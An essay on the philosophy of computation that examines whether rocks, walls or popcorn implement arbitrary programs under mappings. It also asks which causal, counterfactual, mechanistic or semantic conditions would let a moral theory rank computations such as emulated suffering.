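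The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. We run the automaton and copy its sequence of states into the last column. There are 128 ways to fill that column with As and Bs, and six of them are possible runs of a two-state automaton. The others break the rule that a state always leads to the same next state. In AABABAB, for example, A leads first to A and later to B. The stone fits all six runs equally well, because the order of the labels comes entirely from the automaton.

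The intervals can also be shorter than a minute. If we cut the same seven minutes into milliseconds, we get 420,000 intervals, enough for a program with that many steps. As long as the stone's state keeps changing, we can make the intervals as short as we like.

Some critics object that Putnam's states change their meaning over time. Chalmers considers this a misreading. Putnam uses clock times only to pick out the physical states. After that, a particular maximal state has the same label whenever it occurs. In the example, a stone at 10.25 degrees is in state a, whatever the time.

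A more natural objection is that a is not a real physical state, just a list of unrelated ones. Engineers also put many voltages under the label 0, but those voltages lie next to one another, whereas the temperatures in a have gaps between them. Chalmers doesn't pursue this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The distinction would have to be objective if there is an objective fact about whether something has a mind. Tomasik doesn't think there is, so he can give contorted interpretations less weight.

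### A wall that runs WordStar

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) similarly claims that the wall behind his back is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. By this reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs.

Searle doesn't construct the mapping, and Chalmers finds his argument much less detailed than Putnam's. But Searle does trace the problem to how we define computers. We define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects, so a carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of just any material. We define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s, so the physics matters only in so far as it allows that assignment. This freedom in the choice of material lets functionalists run a mind on silicon, but it also lets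 them run it on a wall.

Searle claims that any sufficiently complex object runs every program. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, perhaps by requiring causal relations between the program's states or a mechanism that someone can program and control. He also claims that computational states depend on an observer who assigns them, and he thinks no tighter definition would change this.

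Searle's concession that a tighter definition of computation could exclude the wall but include the laptop matters more for a moral ranking than he suggests. Under such a definition, the two would differ in how they behave under an interpretation, even though people supplied the interpretation. A functionalist could attach moral value to that difference.

### Five gas molecules and a Turing machine

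Putnam labels the state of the whole stone at once, whereas Tomasik's essay on the Reducing Suffering website shows how to give each part of a Turing machine its own physical counterpart. His example machine uses three squares of tape, so five values describe it completely at any moment: the symbols in the three squares, the machine's internal state and the position of its head. Tomasik takes five gas molecules, one for each value, and looks at them at three successive times.

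At each moment, he decides what each molecule's exact position means. For example, he might decide that the third molecule being at (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001) means that the third square contains a 0. The molecules can move in any way, because he assigns meanings to whatever positions they are in.

Consider the two-state machine that writes 0101 on a blank tape. To read the molecules as the start of its run, we need a dictionary with these entries:

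| Molecule | Stands for | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second square | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Third square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Internal state | q1 | q2 | q1 |
| 5 | Head position | 1 | 2 | 3 |

We can change three of the dictionary's fifteen entries by setting the first molecule's second and third entries to 1 and the fourth molecule's second entry to q1. The same gas then becomes a machine that stays in q1 and writes a 1 in every square it visits.

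Tomasik calls this a weak notion of implementation. On this approach, a larger machine needs more molecules, which would explain why Searle asks for a big enough wall. Paul Almond, whom Tomasik quotes, suggests that even a single electron could implement any algorithm under a sufficiently complex interpretation. Tomasik doubts this because implementation usually requires a distinct physical state for each computational state. If an electron's single unchanging state stood for every step of a program, the interpretation would no longer map states to states.

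### Johnson's bag of popcorn

Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, asks us to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some ad hoc interpretation, the moving popcorn has just simulated someone being tortured, but under others it has not. Johnson says a computationalist has no clear answer to whether you tortured anyone: "you both did, and did not". In another version, the popcorn simulates the brain of a sleepy cat under one mapping and suffering on the scale of several genocides under another.

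Johnson doesn't give the mappings, but we can construct them with Putnam's method. Suppose we ran a program that emulates the cat and recorded the state of the computer's memory at each step. We could then divide the shake into as many intervals as there are steps and label the popcorn's state in each interval with the memory state from the corresponding step. A recording of the torture program would give a second set of labels for the same popcorn. Two seconds of shaking could match an hour of torture, because the method doesn't require the shaking to last as long as the experience.

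Whether a wall is running WordStar or a chess game matters little, but the choice of interpretation matters when the programs differ in moral value. Suppose that V gives the cat's nap a value of +1 and the torture a value of −400. The shake is a single event, but it now has both values, so under one interpretation you did something harmless or even slightly good, and under the other you did something terrible.

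Even if we knew the path of every popcorn kernel, the two interpretations would fit those paths equally well, so more information about the popcorn would not help us choose between them. Uncertainty about whether an insect feels pain is different, because a biologist who learns more about the insect may become more confident either way.

The example is even more damaging because leaving the bag alone makes no difference. A bag on a shelf is also an open system, and by Putnam's assumption its physical state never repeats, so it simulates the torture under one interpretation and the cat under another. If a mapping were enough to run a computation, putting the bag down would not prevent the torture, and a theory on which you should avoid running such computations would give you no reason to choose one action over another.

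Inferring suffering from a mapping requires two premises. The first is that a system performs a computation whenever a suitable mapping exists. The second is that performing the right computation is enough for suffering. Together they imply that shaking popcorn is torture, which hardly anyone will accept, so at least one premise has to be rejected. Putnam and Searle reject the second. Functionalists will want to keep it and reject the first, by requiring more than a mapping for a system to implement a computation.

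Johnson says the popcorn only looks like an edge case, because he thinks there is never a principled way to derive what a physical system computes. He concludes that nobody can rank computations morally. The example alone doesn't establish either claim. It shows that an unrestricted choice of mappings gives absurd results, but someone could accept this and still think that some restriction would work for laptops and brains.

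### What the mappings prove

Putnam's construction establishes that for any process p that never repeats a state, and any finite run r of an automaton, there is an interpretation i such that

c(p, i) = r.

The interpretation covers the run that actually occurred. For a rock or a bag of popcorn, we can write the interpretation down only afterwards, because nobody knows beforehand which exact states the object will pass through. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) avoids this problem by replacing the rock with a counting machine, such as a car's milometer. To match an automaton that runs through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3, Bishop labels the first and fourth readings q1, the second and fifth q2, and the third and sixth q3. Because a milometer moves reliably from each reading to the next, we can prepare these labels in advance, but only if we already know the automaton's run.

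Manheim's main objection, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (2024), is that the computation takes place outside the object, because someone has to run the program elsewhere to write the mapping. A list of consecutive integers would serve as well as a rock, with the number N standing for step N of a program, yet nobody thinks that the integers compute anything. Simple mappings differ, he argues, because they take much less work than the program itself and so leave some of the computation to the system.

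One reader replied that a mapping doesn't affect the popcorn and need not exist on paper. If a brain can be conscious before anyone has matched its states to a program, then nobody should have to match the popcorn's states either. This is a good reply to the claim that the computation happens wherever someone builds the mapping, but it doesn't answer Manheim's other point, that the popcorn contributes only a series of distinct states, which any other changing object could have supplied.

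Manheim also argues that mapping every Turing machine to the integers would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can do this. But Putnam only needs to match a finite run. To label a million intervals, we run the machine for a million steps or until it stops, and we don't need to know what it would have done later. The objection does count against the claim that, under these mappings, seven minutes of a rock contain an entire endless computation.

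### What they leave open

WordStar responds to what its user types. If someone types "cat" and deletes the last letter, that session is one run of the program, and we can match the wall's molecules to it. But typing on the wall won't make it do anything that corresponds to adding a letter. At most, the wall has gone through one session with the keystrokes fixed.

Bishop illustrates the difference with a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, so from any position it can either move on or stay put. Once we know that the brake will stay off for seven seconds, each starting position leads to only one sequence, such as q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3, q1. We can then match this sequence to a milometer as easily as we matched ABABABA to the stone.

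This is why Bishop claims less than Putnam. He argues only that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace (the series of states) of an automaton running a given program on a given input. He thinks this is enough to refute functionalism, because if a robot has experiences by virtue of its computer passing through certain states, anything else that passes through corresponding states should have those experiences too. That follows only if experience depends on the trace alone, which a functionalist may deny.

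Putnam accepts that his theorem does not extend to every automaton with inputs and outputs, because we can't freely choose what counts as an input. A stone that can't receive keystrokes, for example, can't run a program that needs them. But he argues that any system with the right inputs and outputs runs the automaton, whatever happens inside it. If so, functionalism reduces to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

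Chalmers describes two automata with the same inputs and outputs. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to work out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. We would not expect a simple device that runs the first to run the second as well, but it would if Putnam's limited result held. A giant lookup table with a person's outward behaviour would then also run that person's automaton, and Tomasik would lose his reason for giving the table less weight.

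Even without inputs, matching the gas to one run of a machine doesn't determine which machine the gas implements. If we changed the two rules that the 0101 machine never uses on a blank tape, the dictionary for the gas molecules would stay the same. Nothing in the gas corresponds to what the machine would have done on reading a 1. Chalmers replies to Putnam that a physical system implements a machine only if it would also follow the rules that a particular run doesn't use.

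The largest gap in the argument is that Putnam's proof assumes the simple mapping account, on which a mapping is enough for implementation, without showing that it is. The result can be read as a discovery that rocks run any program, or as evidence that the account leaves something out. The second reading is more plausible because we can tell a rock from a computer when we need to compute something, but its supporters still have to say what is missing.

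### Every computation or some computation

If a mapping were enough for implementation, Putnam's construction would establish unlimited pancomputationalism. Tomasik's argument that computations and physical processes are the same set needs only the limited form, which is much weaker. The difference lies in a single word:

- Limited: for every process, there is *some* computation that it performs.
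- Unlimited: for every process, *every* computation is one that it performs.

The unlimited claim entails the limited one but not vice versa, just as everyone at a party may speak some language without anyone speaking every language.

Putnam and Tomasik also support their claims differently. Putnam maps the states in an automaton's run onto the states of a stone, whereas Tomasik appeals only to the regularity of physical processes, which doesn't depend on how anyone labels them.

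A fault in Putnam's construction would not refute the limited claim that every physical system performs at least some computations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this claim holds even on accounts that add causal or counterfactual conditions to the mapping. Tomasik gives the example of an automaton that moves from one state to another whatever its input. Any process runs this automaton if we count everything before a certain moment as the first state and everything after it as the second. The popcorn runs it however anyone shakes the bag, so in this case the match does not depend on the details of one run.

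A program that emulates a person in agony has an enormous number of states and responds differently to different inputs. The popcorn matches it only through labels that someone copied from a run of the program. Tomasik can therefore say that the bag computes where each kernel lands while denying that it computes anyone's pain, but only if he can explain what a real implementation needs besides a mapping.

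## Conditions a system must meet to run a program

### Reliable transitions and unused rules

The warming rock passes through 0101 only because it is morning. In the evening, a rock at the same temperature would cool, and the labels that worked at dawn would give the wrong sequence. Chalmers thinks Putnam's construction has this flaw. Putnam showed only that state b followed state a each time a occurred between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers also requires that if the system were in a, however it got there, it would go into b.

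He calls this a strong conditional. The weaker kind, which logicians call a material conditional, can be true just because its condition is never met. "Each time the fire alarm rang last year, everyone left the building" is true if the alarm never rang, but that is no evidence that anyone would have left if it had.

Strong conditionals rule out Putnam's stone because its transitions are unreliable. If a cloud had stopped it warming at 12:03, it would have stayed in state b for two minutes in a row, which breaks the automaton's rule. Strong conditionals also cover rules that a run never uses. The machine that writes 0101 on a blank tape has two rules for reading a 1, and a system implements the machine only if it would have followed those rules had it read a 1. Tomasik's gas molecules fail both requirements. His dictionary gives a meaning to only one exact position per molecule at each moment,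 so if a molecule had been slightly to the left, its position would have had no meaning.

Putnam distrusted counterfactuals. On David Lewis's analysis, their truth depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam thought similarity between worlds was a vaguer notion than the one he was trying to explain. Chalmers replies that he needs only something like a law, not a comparison of worlds. For example, masses attract one another whatever the circumstances, and a force that appeared between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions wouldn't count as gravity.

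He leaves open whether the transition must occur in all circumstances or only in most. If it must occur in all of them, no brain or laptop runs any program, since a hammer blow could interrupt either. If most are enough, someone has to specify which disturbances don't count, and a moral theory that relies on the condition will have borderline cases, such as a failing brain.

### A clock and a dial

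Chalmers then shows that a system can easily meet these conditions if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of distinct states, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever state someone puts it in. Radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock as a dial.

Take an automaton with four states, in which A leads to B, B leads back to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. We can label the combined states of the clock and the dial like this:

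| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |

The dial is at 1, so the system alternates between A and B. If someone had set it to 2, the system would have gone through C and D and then joined the same loop. Every state labeled A would lead to one labeled B, and the other three rules also hold. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, provided the system has a clock that never runs out and a dial with enough settings. Putnam's theorem therefore holds almost unchanged, even with strong conditionals.

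Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. Each can only follow a fixed path until it enters a loop. He says a videotape of his life could go through a matching series of states, but it would not be a cognitive system because, unlike a person, it would not have acted differently in different circumstances.

Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. If a device records every input it receives, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can then label each physical state with the state the automaton would reach after the same history, and no physical state needs two labels. So any system with an input record, a dial and the right outward behaviour implements the automaton and satisfies the strong conditionals. With these additions, the device that always outputs 0 would implement the prime-testing program after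 all.

Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind. Two people who behaved alike would run the same automaton if each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket. Anyone who values the algorithm behind a person's behaviour, as Tomasik does, needs a stricter condition, because a giant lookup table may also meet this one.

### States built from separate parts

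The automata so far have states with no internal structure, so a label such as A applies to the whole system. Chalmers replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. A component might be a square on a Turing machine's tape or a neuron in a model of the brain, and its next value can depend on the present values of the others. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component. These regions must affect one another so that every combination of values, including those that never occur, would lead to the next values the rules specify.

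A small example shows why this is much harder to fake. Suppose an automaton has two components, left and right, which swap values at each step. If it starts in (0, 1), it goes to (1, 0) and back again. We might try to implement it with two clocks, labelling the left clock's successive readings 0, 1, 0, 1 and the right clock's 1, 0, 1, 0. These labels match the automaton's states on the actual run. But suppose the left clock had been on its first reading and the right clock on its second. The labels would be (0, 0), which the automaton would leave unchanged. The clocks would tick on to (1, 1) because neither affects the other, so they don't implement the automaton.

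To avoid this problem, every component has to store a record of all the others. Chalmers describes a three-part system in which each part, at each step, stores the previous contents of all three. Different histories then always leave a part in different states, so the labels can't conflict. But each part triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and Chalmers points out that the system would soon outgrow the known universe. A real bag of popcorn doesn't store records this way, so under Chalmers's conditions it doesn't run Johnson's torture program.

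Chalmers admits that the expanding system still counts as an implementation under his definition, and he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring the same causal mechanism to produce every instance of a transition, or requiring each part to be causally relevant, but he does not develop either idea.

Chalmers also worries that requiring a separate region for each component may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data to wherever there is free space, so a component may not have a region of its own. If an emulated neuron can move around in memory while the real neuron stays put, then under the strict condition the emulated brain and the real one might not count as running the same automaton. Chalmers proposes to say that the computer implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers to each memory location and is mathematically related to the simpler one. But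 the region condition can't simply be dropped, because without it we could define "the left component is 0" as a long list of states of the whole system, and the two clocks would meet the conditions after all.

The reading list *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* quotes Matthias Scheutz's 1999 argument that no account based on matching states with states can overcome Putnam's theorem. Scheutz starts instead from the functions that a physical system realises, and arrives at a notion of "digital system" that picks out systems people could use and perhaps build. This test suits engineers, but a moral theory would need a separate reason to adopt it, because an aphid's nervous system could contain pain even if nobody could use it.

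In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step, because the formalism allows a component's next value to depend in any way on the entire previous state. An automaton could hold two numbers and, at the next step, their sum, without carrying tens or erasing marks. This is awkward for a theory in which it matters how a system reaches its answer, since the formalism allows an automaton that goes from a question to a person's reply in one step.

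In a Turing machine, each square depends only on itself and the head, and Chalmers says we can require the physical parts to have the same limited dependencies. We would then take the algorithm from the Turing machine and use the combinatorial automaton only to state what implementing it requires. Brown finds it unclear whether Chalmers means the automaton to be a separate model of computation or just a common form into which we can translate other models, but the second reading is easier to defend.

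### Mechanisms with a function

Under Chalmers's conditions, a hurricane still computes something. Piccinini and others think only special systems compute, and they add a condition about the functions of a system's parts. On the mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts have functions, and one function of the whole is to process "vehicles", such as strings of digits or trains of nerve impulses, according to a rule. The vehicles must be medium-independent, which means the rule depends only on differences that many materials could display. Addition, for example, works equally well with voltages or beads. A stomach doesn't compute, because digestion depends on the particular chemistry of food.

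The mechanistic account excludes rocks, walls and popcorn, regardless of how their states could be mapped to a computation. It also allows for mistakes. If a computer programmed to calculate f produces the wrong output because of a fault, it has miscomputed on the mechanistic account, whereas on the causal account it has computed a different function, g.

This advantage creates a problem for a moral theory. Nerve damage can cause severe pain because part of the nervous system isn't doing its job. A ranking that covered only successful computations would leave out patients with this kind of pain. To include them, it would have to assign value to what the faulty system actually did, which would again require something like Chalmers's account. Another problem arises if functions come from natural selection or a designer. An exact copy of a suffering brain that formed by chance would then have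 no functions, so it would compute nothing, and its apparent agony wouldn't matter on a computational theory of value.

In their 2024 book, Neal Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings with a stricter test, the robust mapping account. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* groups this account with proposals that use information theory. The account's central condition is that the physical states must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they stand for. Putnam's stone seems to carry too much. Anyone with the table of labels can tell from a temperature of 10.25 degrees that the run has reached its third step, whereas the state A could belong to any of four steps. In a good NOT gate, by contrast, the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 volts gives no information about how long the gate has been switching.

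This test may be harder to pass for brains than for laptops. A neuron that has just fired repeatedly differs chemically from one that has rested, so a description that records only whether a neuron is firing now omits information about what happened before and what will happen next. To pass, the description might have to include much more of the chemistry, and the more it includes, the fewer other systems can share the brain's computation.

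### Representations

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) asks why we say that laptops and nervous systems compute but rarely think to say the same of stomachs, hurricanes or rocks. He gives a semantic answer, that computing systems process representations. Jerry Fodor put it as "no computation without representation". Mark Sprevak, who criticises the causal approach in works including *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation* (2012), also holds a semantic view. On this account, a mapping must still respect causes, but it must also use only physical states that represent something. The stone's temperature represents nothing, so labels alone can't turn the stone into a computer.

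But the semantic account may again make computation depend on observers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that assigning a meaning to a state is just a useful way to predict a system's behaviour. If they are right, and computation needs meaning, whether a brain computes depends on how useful somebody finds a certain description of it. Realists avoid this conclusion by holding that states really have meanings, though they disagree about what gives a state its meaning.

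According to externalism, one realist answer, meanings depend partly on a creature's surroundings. In the standard example, two creatures are physically identical, but one lives among water and the other among a different liquid that looks the same. An inner state that represents water in the first represents the other liquid in the second, so the two are in different computational states. This has the odd moral consequence that a value function could assign different values to two identical brains in identical turmoil because the liquids around them differ. Internalists avoid this problem by tying meaning to the system itself. Frances Egan goes further and identifies computational states by the mathematical objects they represent, such as numbers, which are the same for any two physical duplicates.

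Computation may not need representation at all. Computer scientists define Turing machines without mentioning what the symbols stand for, and a machine that manipulates meaningless symbols according to rules seems to compute. Someone who thinks pain is bad because of how brain states affect one another, rather than because of what they mean, has little reason to add the semantic condition except that it helps answer Putnam's argument.

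### Context and convention

Curtis-Trudel doesn't try to show that Putnam was wrong. If every physical system does implement every computation, the worry is that computational explanations are empty. For example, we explain why a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n numbers by saying that it runs selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest remaining item. Mergesort would have taken time proportional to only n log n. But if every system implements every computation, the laptop was running mergesort too.

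Curtis-Trudel replies that we always ask what a system computes relative to some way of assigning computational labels to its physical states, which the paper calls a labelling scheme. The context supplies the scheme, just as it settles whether "How many are there?" is about packs or cards. Once we fix the engineer's scheme for the laptop, it is a fact that the machine runs selection sort and not mergesort, and we can be wrong about which one it runs.

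This may well be enough for science, where researchers share a purpose, but Johnson's popcorn is a harder case. If the conversation determines the scheme, then changing the topic could change whether shaking the bag tortured anyone. Curtis-Trudel argues that there can be good grounds for choosing a scheme, but grounds based on what we want to explain or predict don't settle whose suffering to prevent, and an insect that might suffer takes no part in the conversation.

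Paul Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, goes further and says that there is no deep fact about whether a system really implements a computation. He sees computation as a matter of convention. We take a "computational stance" towards a desktop computer because this greatly improves our predictions. We could also take it towards a stone, but it would be of little use.

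Schweizer supports this by arguing against causal conditions. He describes a three-state Turing machine that adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s and returns to the start, so that 0110 becomes 0111. He runs the machine by hand, sketching the tape and the head's position after each step. He considers the sketches a physical implementation of the machine, even though no sketch causes the next one. Anyone looking at the page can see that the sequence is correct without knowing how it was produced.

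The example is less damaging than it looks. While Schweizer is drawing, each sketch affects the next, because he reads it and applies the rules. If the sketch had been different, he would have drawn a different one next. Chalmers says much the same about Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows a program by manipulating marks on paper. The marks have the right counterfactual relations to one another, even though those relations depend on a person. Once Schweizer has finished, only a record remains. If the record were an implementation, then printing out the memory states of an emulated person in agony would cause agony, and each new copy would cause more.

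Tomasik can accept that convention partly settles what counts as computing more easily than most people can, because he already thinks that what we count as suffering depends partly on what we choose to care about. Someone who regards pain as a plain fact about a creature can't let a convention decide whether the creature is in pain.

### Taylor's rule

In an online exchange with Johnson about the popcorn, Jessica Taylor proposed that a physical system P embeds a computation C if and only if P would behave differently were C to take on different values. If a variable in a program controls the colour of a screen, changing the variable would change the light the screen emits, so the computer embeds the program. The popcorn would have landed in the same places whatever the cat's brain or the torture program had done, so it embeds neither.

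The rule is hard to state exactly because mathematics determines what a program does with a given input. Asking what would happen if the program had produced a different result is like asking what would happen if 3 plus 4 equaled 8. Taylor acknowledged that the rule would need a theory of such logical counterfactuals and was unsure whether a fully general one exists.

Johnson also objected that if we say the cat's brain has changed, we can pick a new interpretation of the popcorn that fits the change, without altering the popcorn. The popcorn would then count as responding to the brain because we had relabelled the popcorn.

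This works only if the interpretation can change between the actual case and the imagined one. Chalmers's definition doesn't allow that, because a single mapping must cover the automaton's every state and transition, whether or not it occurs. Johnson would therefore need one mapping under which the popcorn tracks every variation in the cat's brain, and he gives no reason to think one exists. His argument is stronger if he means that several fixed mappings may pass the test for the same laptop, since Chalmers agrees that most systems implement more than one automaton. Under Taylor's rule, too, a system can run several computations at once, so the rule excludes the popcorn but doesn't give V a single computation to evaluate.

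### Branches that never run

Almost every proposal that rules out popcorn as running a program relies on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that it would be strange for experience to depend on this. Chalmers summarises the worry with a case in which part of a system is idle, and someone blocks a connection that would have mattered only if that part had become active. This changes nothing that is actually happening in the system, so it is hard to believe that the system's experience changes or disappears. Yet the system no longer satisfies the counterfactuals that made it an implementation of the program.

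Bishop illustrates the worry with a series of robots. The first, R1, looks at a red square, and its program has all the structure that Chalmers requires. Suppose that it has a vivid experience of red. Because the square never changes, we know which way the program will go at each branch, so we can delete a path it won't take to get the next robot. We repeat this until the robot can only go through one fixed series of states. Every robot in the series reports seeing red. If the last robot has no experience, the experience must have faded or stopped along the way, even though each step removed only instructions that the robot was never going to use. Bishop concludes that the last robot experiences whatever the first one did.

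Chalmers answered that the two robots differ because the first is sensitive to its input and the second behaves like a clockwork toy. Bishop responds by imagining a fault that permanently leaves a red square in R1's frame store, the memory that holds its camera image. R1 can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same, much like a human hallucination.

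Bishop's argument goes wrong here. The faulty robot has lost its link to the world, but its program would still respond if the contents of the frame store changed. Chalmers makes this point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. They still have the right structure, because their brains would react if something stimulated the visual cortex. The input is just further inside the system. The robot with the deleted branches no longer has this structure, so the faulty robot doesn't show that losing the branches is harmless, though the original puzzle remains.

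In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a version that involves no doubtful mappings. He starts with a program R that is conscious by Chalmers's standards and runs on an input X. We can fix the input in advance, which gives R′, and then remove the branches that X never triggers, which gives R″. A toy program that controls a robot hand on a stove illustrates these steps, though it is far too simple to feel anything. Its input X is a temperature of 50 degrees. The last row goes one step further than Tomasik does.

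| Version | Instructions | Force at 50° | Force at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Read the temperature t. If t is above 45, set damage to t − 45 and pull away with force 2 × damage. Otherwise, stay still. | 10 | 0 |
| R′ | The same, but with t always 50 | 10 | 10 |
| R″ | Set damage to 50 − 45. Pull away with force 2 × damage. | 10 | 10 |
| Recording | Pull away with force 10. | 10 | 10 |

At 50 degrees, R and R″ do the same subtraction and multiplication. R also checks whether 50 is more than 45 and contains an instruction to stay still, which it doesn't reach on this input. Tomasik thinks Chalmers's view implies that R″ is less conscious than R on the same input, and he shares Bishop's doubts about that conclusion.

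A functionalist can use counterfactuals to decide which program a system runs, but ignore the unused branches when deciding how much the run matters. Neither Bishop nor Tomasik considers this reply. Chalmers's definition of implementation entails only that R and R″ are different programs, so V can still give them the same value. Labelled popcorn still wouldn't count as running R″, because R″ has rules of its own. If damage had been 7, the force would have been 14, and no labelled popcorn behaves like that. Chalmers himself would probably reject this reply, since he regards sensitivity to different inputs as the mark of a cognitive system.

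The recording produces the same force without subtracting or multiplying anything, so it lacks the calculations that happened in R. If the value is lower in the recording, unused branches needn't be the reason. Bishop conflates removing unused branches with removing calculations when he treats a robot without branches as equivalent to a milometer with suitable labels. Deleting the unused branches leaves a computer in which one value still produces another. To turn that computer into a milometer, we also have to remove the calculations.

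Colin Klein replied to the objection in 2008 with a different account of implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls dispositional. On this account, a system runs a program when its states manifest dispositions to move to the right next states. A thing can manifest a disposition even when the matching counterfactual is false. Suppose sugar is dissolving in tea, and a device is set to remove it if the tea gets any hotter. The sugar would not have dissolved in hotter tea, but it still manifests its solubility, because the device has done nothing and the sugar is dissolving in the usual way.

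Klein treats idle parts of a computer like the idle device. A system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, so it doesn't need the structure that only other inputs would use. R and R″ can therefore go through the same computational activity at 50 degrees, and Maudlin's blocked connection makes no difference. The stone still doesn't run a program, because the sun drives it from one temperature to the next and it has no disposition of its own to warm up. But a clock does have a disposition to move from each reading to the next, so Klein's account seems to need Chalmers's requirement of separate parts as well to rule out a clock running a mind.

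### Whether value can depend on what did not happen

Suppose two patients are in pain for a minute, with the same activity in every neuron, but a surgeon has cut one fibre in the second patient's brain that would not have fired anyway. Few people would say the second patient's pain was less bad. This supports Maudlin and suggests that V should ignore counterfactuals about idle parts.

V still has to include some counterfactuals, though, because on V what matters is processes, not lists of states. To say that one neuron made another fire is to say, at least roughly, that the second would not have fired without the first. Without such claims, all that is left of a brain is a list of states in order, which a stone with labels or a stack of printouts can match. Klein's approach sets a reasonable limit by including only the dispositions of the parts that were active.

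Tomasik prefers to treat implementation as a matter of degree. He imagines a program with two branches: if the day is windy in London, Santa Claus visits New York, and otherwise the Earth orbits the sun. On a still day the Earth orbits as usual, so one branch has run correctly, but Santa would not have visited if it had been windy. Tomasik thinks this counts against interpreting the still air as an implementation of the program but doesn't completely rule it out. He can be flexible because he denies that consciousness is a further fact beyond the physics, so he doesn't have to say that deleting one particular branch makes consciousness disappear. He remarks that he would face "some big headaches" if he thought consciousness were a further fact.

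Even for him, the choice would matter in practice. An operator might know every input that an emulated person will receive during a painful minute. If unused branches make the pain morally worse, the operator can delete them beforehand and claim to have done less harm, although the emulation will perform the same calculations and cry out at the same moments. On Klein's account, or with a value function that ignores unused branches, the deletion makes no moral difference.

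## How one device can run several computations at once

Causal and counterfactual conditions rule out the claim that stones and popcorn run every program. But one device can still run several computations at once, because even a simple logic gate can meet these conditions under several interpretations.

### Relabelling

Some gates output a high voltage only when both of their input voltages are high. The first two columns of this table show how such a gate behaves physically, and the other two each show a way to label that behaviour.

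| Inputs | Output | High means 1 | High means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the function AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Each interpretation uses the same labels throughout and covers all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur, so both meet Chalmers's conditions.

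*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) lists eight functions for a gate of this kind, because we can choose the labels for each input and the output separately. For example, swapping only the output's labels turns AND into NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1.

A string of digits can be read in even more ways. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering describes a machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010. In ordinary binary notation, it has computed 1 + 1 = 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we instead swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13.

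In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out that an adding device can also multiply. If we read every number x as 2 to the power of x, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules rely on this. The user adds two lengths, but the scale is logarithmic, so the answer is a product.

### Regrouping

Relabelling keeps the same physical states together and changes only their names. We can also change which states share a name. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, imagines a nerve cell with two inputs and three ranges of voltage: low (below 25 millivolts), middle (25 to 50) and high (above 50). It behaves like this:

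| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First input low** | low | middle | middle |
| **First input middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **First input high** | middle | middle | high |

If low and middle voltages both count as 0 and high counts as 1, the cell computes AND. If only low counts as 0, and middle and high both count as 1, it computes OR. High counts as 1 in both cases, so the difference comes from whether we count middle as 0 or 1.

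As with the device that cycles through four states, not every grouping works. If low and high shared one label, the same input labels could lead to different output labels, because two high inputs give a high output but a high and a low input give a middle one.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a similar device that works with three voltage ranges, 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 volts. It emits 7–10 volts if exactly one input is in that range, 0–3 volts if both inputs are in the lowest range, and 4–6 volts otherwise. If only 7–10 volts counts as 1, the device computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If 4–6 volts also counts as 1, it computes OR. They note that these mappings meet Chalmers's extra conditions, and that Chalmers doesn't find such cases alarming.

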